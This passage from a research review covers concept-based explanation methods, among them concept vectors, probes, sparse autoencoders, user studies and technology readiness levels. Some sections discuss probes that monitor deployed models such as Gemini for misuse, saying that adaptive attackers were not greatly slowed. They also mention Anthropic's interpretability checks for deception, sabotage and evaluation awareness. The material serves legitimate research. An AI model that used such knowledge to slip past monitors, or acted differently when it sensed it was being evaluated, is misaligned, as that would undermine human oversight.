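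### Abusive language

Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, tested classifiers that flag abusive posts. The training data for their older classifiers predated the COVID-19 pandemic and contained none of the anti-Asian abuse that came with it. Some of that abuse was explicit, with insults or profanity, and the rest was implicit, such as a tweet insisting that the disease was really "wuhanvirus".

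For each concept they collected 100 tweets, averaged the activations of five drawn at random to get a CAV, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. They had first trained a linear classifier against random tweets, as Kim and colleagues did with images, but the results depended so heavily on the choice of random tweets that they were not reproducible. They then computed TCAV scores for the class "abusive" on 2,000 random tweets and compared them with how well each classifier handled two sets of pandemic tweets:

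| Training data | TCAV, explicit abuse | TCAV, implicit abuse | F1, mostly explicit tweets | F1, mostly implicit tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| General tweets | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Pandemic tweets, mostly implicit abuse | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The concept scores match the pattern of errors. The F1 scores make that pattern look stronger than it is, because 43% of the mostly explicit set was abusive, compared with only 19% of the other set. AUC does not depend on the share of abusive examples, and for the Wikipedia classifier it fell only from 0.74 to 0.64.

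Random images give an average TCAV score of 0.5, but random tweets gave 0.00 for every classifier. This is probably because the CAV was computed by averaging concept examples without subtracting anything, so it includes whatever all tweets have in common. Moving towards an ordinary tweet lowers the abuse score, so a concept that slightly raises the abuse score could still get a TCAV score of zero. Subtracting the mean of the random tweets would remove the shared part. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships Learned by Abusive Language Classifiers* (2023) returns to linear classifiers trained against random examples, so there is no settled method for text.

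Nejadgholi and colleagues also used the scores to choose training data. They averaged each new tweet with two explicitly abusive ones and recomputed the TCAV score, which drops if the new tweet is not explicit abuse. Adding the 3,000 lowest-scoring tweets to the Wikipedia classifier's training data raised F1 on the mostly implicit set from 0.27 to 0.61 and left it at 0.82 on Wikipedia comments. Adding the 4,000 tweets the classifier was least confident about gave 0.54 and 0.79, and adding all 16,000 gave 0.58 and 0.78. They picked the best number of tweets for each method by its results on the test tweets, which inflates F1 for both, but the TCAV method also did better at most of the other sizes they tried.

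### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A large language model outputs a probability for every possible next token rather than for a short list of classes, and researchers usually want to know about broad properties of a text, such as its topic or the user's intent. Both families of concept methods have later versions suited to this.

The linear probe descends from the supervised family. It is the same classifier that produces a CAV, applied to every token and averaged over a text of *n* tokens:

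probe score = (*w* · *x*₁ + *w* · *x*₂ + … + *w* · *x*ₙ) / *n*

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the tokens' activations at one layer, and *w* is the learned list of weights.

The sparse autoencoder takes the place of matrix factorization, with a far larger set of directions. A layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, outputs 3,584 numbers per token, and one common sparse autoencoder for it has about 131,000 dictionary entries. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write it as two steps:

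*z* = *σ*(*xW*ₑ + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *zW*_d + *b*_d

The encoder turns an activation *x* into a long list *z*, which gives the amount of each entry. The function *σ* sets small amounts to zero. The decoder then multiplies each amount by that entry's direction and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (number of non-zero amounts in *z*)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once.

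Suppose a layer outputs two numbers and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0) for "court", (0, 1) for "fee" and (0.6, 0.8) for "court fee". For the activation (3, 4.5), "court" and "fee" together give a perfect reconstruction and a loss of 2*λ*. "Court fee" alone gives (3.24, 4.32), with a squared error of 0.09 and a loss of 0.09 + *λ*. The combined entry therefore gives the lower training loss whenever *λ* is above 0.09, even if the later layers process courts and fees separately. A low loss does not show that the entries are the concepts the model uses.

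In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations.

The entries also have no names at first. Researchers usually give another language model the texts that activate an entry most strongly and have it write a short label. They publish these labels in catalogues such as Neuronpedia.

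### Readable concepts and faithful ones

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, made an early attempt to compare these methods on text. To measure faithfulness, they changed an activation and recorded the change in the model's output. One of their edits removes a concept with direction *v* from an activation *h*:

*h* − (*v* · *h* / *v* · *v*) *v*

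To measure readability, they took the tokens that most activate a concept and calculated how similar their meanings are. A concept that responds to "north", "west" and "eastern" gets a high score. They did the same for the tokens that the concept makes the model more likely to produce.

Three people rated the readability of 100 entries from a sparse autoencoder and 100 single neurons in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The automatic score for the input side had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the human ratings, about the same as the 0.67 for an established method in which GPT-4 writes and tests a label. For the output side, the correlation was 0.80 for the automatic score and 0.12 for the GPT-4 method. The GPT-4 method cost about a dollar per concept and gave less repeatable results.

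Faithfulness and readability were only weakly correlated (0 to 0.3), so a user who keeps the concepts that are easiest to understand does not necessarily keep the ones that most affect the model's output.

The sparse autoencoder did better than single neurons on every measure shown, and a direction found with TCAV's method did better still. The comparison with TCAV is weak because it used only one concept, harmful questions, for which Li and colleagues had supplied examples. They compared that concept's direction with the average of 100 random entries, including ones with no clear meaning.

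### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Larger tests followed in 2025. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with two tasks. In detection, a method has to recognise texts that contain a concept. In steering, it has to make the model write about the concept, usually by adding a multiple of the concept's direction to the activations. This addition is the same kind of step as in TCAV's sensitivity formula, but it is large and is actually carried out.

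The experiments used two layers in each of two Gemma models and 500 concepts per layer, all taken from the published labels of sparse autoencoder entries. The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept. A language model scored the steered texts from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

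| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
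| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Wu and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders are not competitive on either task. Much of their weakness in detection comes from relying on the published descriptions to choose an entry. Choosing it with labelled examples instead raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. Detection was also an easy test, since counting words did almost as well as reading the model's activations.

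The linear probe's results matter more for concept-based explanation, because it was among the best methods at detection but nearly the worst at steering. The difference of means detected equally well and steered more than twice as well. Pahde and colleagues likewise found in image networks that an accurate probe can be a poor guide to what would happen if the concept changed.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, focused on detection under difficult conditions. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page, and trained probes on up to 128 sparse autoencoder entries. They expected these probes to do better with little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a change in the kind of text, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful entries is less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training set.

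Most of the comparisons simulated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Under ordinary conditions, this practitioner chose a sparse autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average accuracy on new data was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone. The results were similar when data were scarce or classes were unbalanced. When labels were wrong, and on eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, the probes were compared directly, and ordinary logistic regression did better on average.

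Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for one practical task, recognising harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some of them disguised in ways absent from the training data. A linear probe reached an AUC above 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a few sparse autoencoder entries were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Part of the loss came from the reconstruction, since a probe on the reconstructed activations lost about 0.002 of AUC on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

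These two sets of results are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. The comparison at Google DeepMind is also slightly biased against sparse autoencoders, because the team had used them to clean the data. One of the most predictive entries responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. If the team had not corrected this, the linear probe might have learned to rely on punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults by looking at the texts that scored highest on an ordinary probe, so the Google DeepMind team may not have needed a sparse autoencoder to find the problem.

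### What the replies establish

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect decomposition into concepts need not make a probe generalise better, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the entries are good concepts. He also proposed counting a probe as an interpretability method only if someone uses its direction for something beyond sorting texts, since otherwise it is an ordinary classifier with unusual inputs. Smith and colleagues accepted part of this and said that their decision rested on several failed applications and known defects, with the probing result as only one factor.

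*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) replies that the negative results all concern concepts the researcher already had in mind. Probes cannot identify new concepts, and the baselines in AxBench do not address this limitation. Ghorbani and colleagues made the same case for automatic concept discovery in images. However, the reply weakens the claim for sparse autoencoders from finding the model's true concepts to generating hypotheses that need testing by other means.

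Other papers defended steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports better results after discarding entries that have little effect on the expected output tokens. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that correlation with a behaviour is not the best sole criterion for choosing entries, partly because a dictionary can split one concept among several similar entries.

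Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches between an entry and a tag for each site. Prompting still worked better than steering with these entries, but on several sites steering came close to Wu and colleagues' results for light fine-tuning.

That makes it hard to blame the dictionary alone for the first AxBench scores. But the new and old scores measure different things. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and asked each method to produce it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with the entries and kept the tags that fitted best. Someone who needs a particular concept may find no matching entry. The simpler tags also made the task easier, since prompting scores rose too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and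 think it more useful in research, where it can check a label. If turning up an entry called "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label describes something the entry causes.

### Detectors in deployed models

The most developed practical use in 2026 is detection with plain probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting attempts to misuse Google's Gemini models for cyberattacks. A probe adds very little cost because it uses activations the model already computes, while having a second language model read every request could double the cost.

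Their main difficulty was that existing probe designs did poorly on long prompts after training on short texts. They used short texts because training on long ones raised the cost more than tenfold. Averaging the scores across tokens explains part of the problem. Suppose a probe for "legal advice" gives ten neighbouring tokens a score of 4 and every other token −1. The average is 1.5 in a text of 20 tokens, so the probe detects the advice, but −0.95 in a text of 1,000 tokens, so the probe misses it.

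Kramár and colleagues handled the shift in several ways:

- Some of their designs take the highest score instead of the average, either for single tokens or for windows of ten. In the example, the best window scores 4 in both texts.
- They trained on varied material, including conversations with several turns and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and found that a better design alone was not enough.
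- They trained each design from many random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data.
- They let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to a language model. With about 8% of prompts passed on, the error rate was lower than for either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

Every test set differed from the training data in some way. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro acting as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probes did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The findings informed probes that Google has since put into user-facing versions of Gemini.

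This is stronger evidence of practical use than any of the medical or driving studies offers, but it supports using the probe as a detector, not as an explanation. A detector only has to keep missed cases and false alarms low on the inputs it receives, while an explanation has to establish whether Gemini uses the same information to write its answer and whether the probe responds to the concept itself or to something that reliably accompanies it. The changes that improved the detector also made it less useful as an explanation, because the best designs pass the activations through a small neural network and no longer give one direction that an analyst could name, compare or add to an activation.

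Anthropic has reported using concept methods to detect harmful content and to examine models before release. Its *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes tests in which internal probes caught harmful content that external classifiers missed, and external classifiers caught content that the probes missed. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with sparse autoencoder entries and other interpretability tools in its alignment assessment for behaviour such as deception or sabotage. Its report on Claude Mythos Preview includes probes for emotion concepts and experiments that inhibited the model's internal representations of being under evaluation. The inhibition experiments come closer to explanation than a probe reading does, because they intervene on the model. But Anthropic chose the concepts, ran the tests and interpreted the results, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests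 without access to the model's activations.

### A library for language models

Most of these studies relied on code written for one project. Interpreto (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), an open-source Python library, combines the steps of automatic concept discovery in one package for text classifiers and text generators. According to IRT Saint Exupéry, the French research institute that led the work, the partners included Renault and Thales.

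The library works with models in the widely used Hugging Face format. It splits a model at a chosen layer, collects activations, learns concepts from them, labels the concepts and estimates how much each one affects the output. It offers 15 ways of learning concepts, including *k*-means, non-negative factorization and five kinds of sparse autoencoder. Labels can come from the most strongly activating texts, from vocabulary items or from a language model. CAVs and supervised probes are planned but not yet included, so the library cannot yet run the abusive-language test.

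The library's seven concept metrics cover how closely the concepts reconstruct the activations, how few are active at once, how consistent they are between runs, and how much an explanation helps predict the model's output. None of them tests the effect of deleting or inserting concepts, although the library offers both tests for its scores of individual words. A user could therefore get good values for reconstruction, sparsity and stability without learning whether the model uses the concepts.

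Poché and colleagues tested the software on more than 15 model architectures and mention one industrial application. A small analysis takes minutes on an ordinary graphics card, while a large sparse autoencoder can take hours. In their debugging example, which shows the kind of fault a concept list might expose, an emotion classifier seems to confuse "fear" with "sadness" because two data sources number the emotions differently.

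### Music, heartbeats and graphs

Outside images and text the evidence is thinner, and much of the work adapts an existing method to a new kind of input.

Francesco Foscarin and colleagues examined a network that identifies the composer of a piano piece. They used TCAV to test concepts defined by musicologists, and a form of factorization to pick out passages for a listener to interpret. The network's input is notes from a score rather than recorded sound, which makes concepts such as a type of accompaniment easier to isolate. In a recording, the instrument, the room and the microphone would all affect the activations, as backgrounds do in photographs.

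Crabbé and van der Schaar compared TCAR with TCAV on heartbeat recordings, a type of time series. Their network learned only to separate normal from abnormal beats, and the concepts were specific kinds of abnormal beat. Every example of a concept therefore belonged to the abnormal class, so the comparison could not test how either score behaves when a concept appears in both classes. Concepts that develop over a longer period, such as a slow change in rhythm, would be harder to define with examples of single beats.

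Graph networks classify things made of linked nodes, such as molecules or social networks. Lucie Charlotte Magister and colleagues adapted ACE to graph networks as GCExplainer. It clusters the activations of individual nodes with *k*-means and shows each concept as the small neighbourhoods around the nodes nearest the cluster's centre. Some of their test graphs contained planted shapes, such as a five-node "house", so they could check whether the clusters matched those shapes. For real molecules, a chemist has to judge whether a recurring neighbourhood means anything.

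### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Games are one of the few settings where researchers can test concepts that people do not already have. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Thomas McGrath and colleagues first used linear probes to trace when and where human chess concepts appeared in its network during training.

Lisa Schut and colleagues then searched for concepts that players might not know. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) distinguishes concepts visible in a single position from "dynamical" concepts, which involve a sequence of positions. A plan to give up material now for an attack later is of the second kind. To find such concepts, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with one it had considered and rejected. They looked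 for a vector *v* with few non-zero entries that satisfies

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at each step

where *z*⁺ is the activation along the preferred line and *z*⁻ the activation along the rejected one.

Many vectors can meet this condition, so they applied two filters. A concept had to be new, meaning that activations from AlphaZero's games could express it better than activations from human games. It also had to be teachable. To test this, they trained a weaker copy of the network on positions that represented the concept and checked whether it then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in other such positions.

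In the final test, four leading grandmasters solved puzzles chosen to represent the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

The result is unusual because the concepts had no names and the players received no verbal explanation. They learned from examples and were then tested on new puzzles to check that they had not simply memorised moves. AlphaZero's playing strength also gives a good reason to trust its choice of move, whereas medicine lacks such a reason when a network appears to use an unfamiliar sign. However, the study compared only four players, each with their own earlier score, so practice with this kind of puzzle could account for part of the gain. The improvement also does not establish that the players grasped the same idea that the vector represents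 in the network, since they may have found their own reasons for the same moves.

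## What people can do with concept explanations

The grandmaster experiment tested what players could do with AlphaZero's concepts, not whether they liked them. Studies with other participants set tasks of varying difficulty: some ask people to recognise a concept, some ask them to predict the model's output, and a few measure whether people make better decisions. People can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another.

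### Recognising a concept

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's concepts with an intruder task. Participants saw six images, five from one concept and one from elsewhere, and had to pick the odd one out. Thirty participants answered on average 99% of the questions correctly for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. ACE removes outliers from its concepts, which probably made the intruders easy to spot.

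In a second test, 30 participants chose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class. They picked the concept as more meaningful 95.6% of the time, then described it in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77% of the answers. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". People can therefore agree that a concept is meaningful but disagree about what it is, which matters because a network that relies on faces differs from one that relies on whole people.

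Researchers still use tests of this kind. For *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants matched a highlighted region to one of five concepts, marked which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) object in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that matching images to concepts is too simple a task to measure what people have learned about a model. The same objection applies to the matching test for HU-MCD.

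### How many concepts people can handle

Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through an online marketplace, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each participant saw ten photographs with one of four kinds of explanation: 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or ten example images per class. Those in the concept groups ticked every concept they saw in each photograph. The interface turned the ticks into scores for four scene classes, and participants then chose the class they thought the model had predicted.

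| Explanation | Concepts present that people ticked | Correct class | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

For the concept groups, "correct class" means that the participant's ticks gave the model's predicted class the highest score. Guessing would give 25%. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the correct ticks would lead to the model's prediction. A participant who recognized every concept correctly would therefore have scored 100%, and the lost accuracy came from people overlooking concepts or seeing ones that were not there. One explanation for "bedroom" adds 4.2 points for a bed and subtracts 1.5 for a coffee table, so a person who misses the bed could easily end up with another class.

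Participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing that longer lists matched more of the model's predictions. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should have no more than 32 concepts, a limit that reflects what people prefer. The prediction results suggest a lower limit, because participants took more than twice as long with 32 concepts as with 8 and were no more accurate. Existing methods use far more than 32, including 112 concepts for bottleneck models on bird photographs and 1,197 for Network Dissection.

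### Concepts, heatmaps and plain images

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, compared concept explanations with saliency maps in a harder prediction task. Their 465 participants studied photographs together with the model's outputs and one kind of explanation, then predicted its output for new photographs without any explanation. The comparison included ACE, CRAFT and the researchers' own method, VisionLogic, which blurs parts of a photograph to find the region that keeps an internal feature active. Averaging the three sessions of each task gives these accuracies:

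| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Saliency map | 63.0% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| ACE | 68.7% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| CRAFT | 60.5% | 89.4% | 78.5% |
| VisionLogic | 85.3% | 98.1% | 83.8% |

Neither ACE nor CRAFT clearly beat saliency maps, or even giving participants no explanation. VisionLogic was significantly better than every alternative on the husky and wolf task, where the model had a bias for participants to discover. It was also significantly better than ACE and CRAFT on the otter and beaver task. None of the explanations helped on the fox task, which was about understanding the model's failures.

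Fel and colleagues had used the same type of test and reported that CRAFT gave significant improvements in two of three scenarios. Geng and colleagues adapted the datasets, which may explain part of the difference. They also criticise the earlier statistical analysis for not checking its assumptions. Each team found that its own method worked best, so a comparison by a team with no method of its own would be stronger evidence than either result. Such comparisons are more common for heatmaps. Müller (2024), in *How explainable AI affects human performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, and has since described the maps as useful only under very restricted conditions.

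Sixt and colleagues used an even simpler alternative to concept explanations. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which differ in leg position. In the training data, the animal's colour and block shape also partly predicted the class. Generating the pictures let the researchers change one attribute at a time and measure how much each affected the trained network. The network relied mainly on the legs, then on colour and, less strongly, on block shape, while changing the background had no consistent effect.

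In one study, 240 participants judged which attributes affected a neural network's output. One group saw a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how confidently the network had assigned them to each animal. Another group saw automatically discovered concepts, and a third saw pictures altered to change the network's output. The group that saw the grid gave better answers than the group that saw concepts, and did about as well as the group that saw altered pictures.

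This result may understate what concept explanations can do. Sixt and colleagues could not use the non-negative factorization that Zhang and colleagues recommend, because the network's activations included negative numbers. The five concepts they showed were only weakly correlated with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34). Even so, the grid is a sensible minimum standard, because it takes almost no effort to make and needs no access to the network's activations.

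### Making decisions with a bottleneck model

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) measured people's own decisions in two studies. In one, 363 participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 told apart two species of sparrow. Each model used only six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Participants either worked without the model, saw its answer, saw its answer and concepts, or saw both and could change the concepts to update the answer.

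| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

The model alone was right on 80% of these items, by design. Adding concepts to its answer made no significant difference to overall accuracy in either study. On emails that the model had misclassified, participants who saw concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. Concept explanations should help people catch a model's errors in this way, but the result only just reached significance (*p* = 0.047) and did not recur in the sparrow study.

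About a third of the participants who could edit the concepts never did so. Excluding them raises that group's accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone. Bogani and colleagues take this as evidence that interaction matters. They doubt that motivation explains the whole improvement, because the same exclusion made no difference with the emails. But the people who edited concepts had chosen to do so, and the other group still included its less motivated participants. A fairer test would require a random selection of participants to check the concepts.

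The sparrow study also had favourable conditions, because Bogani and colleagues picked photographs in which all six features were visible and checked the labels by hand. Clinicians have shown similarly small gains from explanations.

### A railway AI with imprecise concepts

In all these studies, people needed to understand what the concept images had in common. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) examined this directly with a simulated AI that classified photographs of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not. Each decision was explained with five snippets from other photographs, which supposedly showed what the AI had detected. Müller made all the decisions and explanations by hand to control how well the snippets matched the photograph.

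Suppose the photograph showed a person walking on the tracks. The person's position relative to the tracks matters a lot for danger, and the exact action matters less. A useful generalisation would therefore show some people walking on the tracks and others standing on them. This would suggest that the AI had learned "being on the tracks" rather than one particular scene. Müller expected participants to rate such generalisations as highly as precise matches, and higher than explanations that showed the same wrong action every time.

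Thirty-three people without railway expertise each judged 60 cases. They said whether the AI's decision was correct, rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job, named the concept and explained their rating.

| Type of concept | Relation to tracks | Action | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Same as in the photograph | Same | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | Same | Varied | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | Same | The same wrong action in all five | 56.6 |
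| Wrong relation | Varied | Same | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | None | Varied, with only a detail such as clothing in common | 31.9 |

Participants rated generalisations below precise matches and no differently from wrong actions. They noticed errors in the relevant feature, since wrong relations lowered the AI's rating by about 23 points. Their own labels fit this pattern, as 77% overall mentioned the relation to the tracks and 39% mentioned an action.

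Müller suggests that participants may not have noticed the actions, or may have assumed that more similar snippets are always better. Their comments support the second explanation, because they often called concepts too imprecise but never too precise. A third possibility is that the precise concepts already varied enough in people, clothing and surroundings. The preference is also partly reasonable, since a person walking on the tracks may leave them sooner than someone standing there.

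*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) avoided that ambiguity by varying the background of the photographs, which had nothing to do with danger. If all five concept images have the same background, the AI has probably used it and may fail when the background is different. An instruction video had warned the 59 participants about too much similarity, but their average ratings did not differ significantly between repeated backgrounds (55.0) and varied ones (53.6). Only five participants preferred varied backgrounds by at least five points, while 14 preferred repeated ones. When the person's distance from the tracks varied across the images, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same.

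### What this means for safety reviewers

A safety reviewer could make the same mistake. If nearly all the dangerous scenes in the training data came from one rail yard, the network might learn to recognise the yard, and the concept images would look consistent enough to reassure the reviewer. Real cases would be harder to spot than the experimental ones, because the images might share only sunny weather or a rural setting rather than an identical background.

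Reviewers may also judge an AI on a task it was not given. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants were told that a simulated AI only had to detect people and could not assess danger. The position of a missed person still affected ratings more than anything else. In the third experiment, the average rating was 45 when the AI missed someone on the tracks close to the train and 85 when the missed person was far away and clear of the tracks. Reviewers should consider danger when assessing the whole train, but here it distorted their ratings of one component.

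All the railway participants were lay people, and Müller expects AI specialists and railway experts to judge differently. Train drivers, for example, pay attention to body language and intentions. But expertise may not solve the problem, since training often fails to remove biases. Sixt and colleagues also found in pilot studies that people considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

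A checklist would therefore be safer than asking reviewers for a general impression. Before seeing any explanation, reviewers could list which features should stay constant across the concept images and which should vary, then check each one. The organisers could also include models with known faults to measure how many the reviewers catch.

### Why such studies are difficult and rare

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey that Zofia Frackowiak ran for her master's thesis, comparing ACE with ProtoPNet, which uses learned prototypes, and RISE, which produces heatmaps. Even this simple comparison needed a lot of preparation. Pilot participants struggled with the different visual formats, so Frackowiak redrew all the explanations in one style. Because of the pilot, she also chose ten familiar animals, so that respondents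 could judge whether an anatomical feature was present.

The survey's 148 respondents chose up to two favourites from as many as six explanations per photograph. ProtoPNet received 1,045 points, ACE 763 and RISE 643. Respondents who had used explanation methods before preferred ProtoPNet more strongly, while those without that experience preferred ACE. Choices also correlated with the features respondents expected to matter, such as an elephant's trunk for ACE and a tiger's stripes for ProtoPNet. Respondents may therefore have preferred explanations that confirmed their expectations, and the survey did not test whether the explanations were faithful.

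Most papers on explanation methods probably include no test with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Of these, 253 had terms in their title or abstract that suggested a test with people, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) had run one. The true share must be higher, because the search terms included "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", the phrase in the title of Sixt and colleagues' paper. Suh and colleagues argue that even if their count were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%. An earlier review they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found that one in five included an evaluation with users.

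Many of the 128 studies were weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Many only tested whether people found an explanation "explainable", or compared it with an obviously worse one.

### Explanations for engineers

Some explanations are meant for engineers, so lay people may be the wrong judges of them. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, explanation methods already help data scientists debug and validate models in production. Engineers can spend an hour on one explanation and then run other tests, so a false lead wastes their time rather than causing a wrong decision. Ramaswamy and colleagues also expect that developers may accept more complicated explanations if they are more accurate.

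The reply is partly fair, because nearly all the evidence above comes from students and online volunteers and tells us little about whether an experienced engineer would find a fault using CRAFT. But that is a reason to run different tests, not to skip testing. Suh and colleagues cite evidence that experts can be vastly overconfident about explanation methods they helped to design. Engineers also have options that take less work, including the sorted grid that did better than concepts in Sixt and colleagues' study.

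A suitable trial would give engineers several networks, some with a planted fault. Half the engineers would use concept explanations, and the other half would use only the networks' outputs. The trial would record how many faults the engineers find, how long they take and how often they report a fault that isn't there. Sixt and colleagues have published their picture generator, which could supply the training data for such networks.

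## How technology readiness is assessed

An organisation considering a new tool needs to know how closely the tool's tests have resembled the intended use. Engineers often express this as a technology readiness level (TRL), a grade from 1 for basic principles to 9 for a system proven in operation. Reviewers assign the grade in a technology readiness assessment, based on the evidence available at the time.

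### The nine levels

A NASA researcher devised the first version of the scale in 1974, according to GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020). GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal programmes. The original scale had seven levels, and NASA expanded it to nine in the 1990s. The US Department of Defense later adopted the scale for buying weapons, and the European Commission has used it in research funding since 2014. NASA's definitions amount to the following:

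| Level | What exists or works | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | On paper |
| 2 | A concept for a technology or application | On paper |
| 3 | The critical function, as a proof of concept | Analysis and early experiments |
| 4 | A component or breadboard | Laboratory |
| 5 | A component or breadboard | Relevant environment |
| 6 | A model or prototype of the system or a subsystem | Relevant environment |
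| 7 | A prototype of the system | Operational environment (for NASA, space) |
| 8 | The finished system | Qualification tests |
| 9 | The finished system | Real missions |

A breadboard is a rough working assembly of parts that need not look like the final product.

Levels 4 to 7 depend on how much of the system the developers tested and where they tested it. In a tool that classifies photographs of moles in a dermatology clinic, for example, the neural network is one component of a system that also includes the camera, the software that crops each photograph and the screen on which the doctor reads the result. Parts that work separately can fail when combined, for instance if the software crops out the edge of the mole.

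In a laboratory, the developers control the conditions, for example by testing the network on a public dataset. The operational environment is the clinic, with its own staff and patients. A relevant environment reproduces the aspects of the operational environment that could make the technology fail. For the mole classifier, these might include the clinic's cameras, its lighting and its patients' range of skin tones. Defining a relevant environment therefore requires stating the intended use first, and a technology that is mature in one environment may be less mature in another.

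The wording of the levels also varies between organisations. A full-scale prototype that works in a relevant environment reaches level 7 in the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels*, but would be at level 6 by NASA's definitions. The European Commission's version refers only to "technology" at levels 4 to 6, so it drops the distinction between components and systems. Its levels 5 and 6 differ only in that the technology is "validated" at level 5 and "demonstrated" at level 6. A grade therefore means little unless the reviewers say which definitions they used.

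### An assessment step by step

GAO's guide, which draws on discussions with more than 180 experts, divides an assessment into five steps: planning, choosing the technologies to assess, grading them, writing the report, and acting on it.

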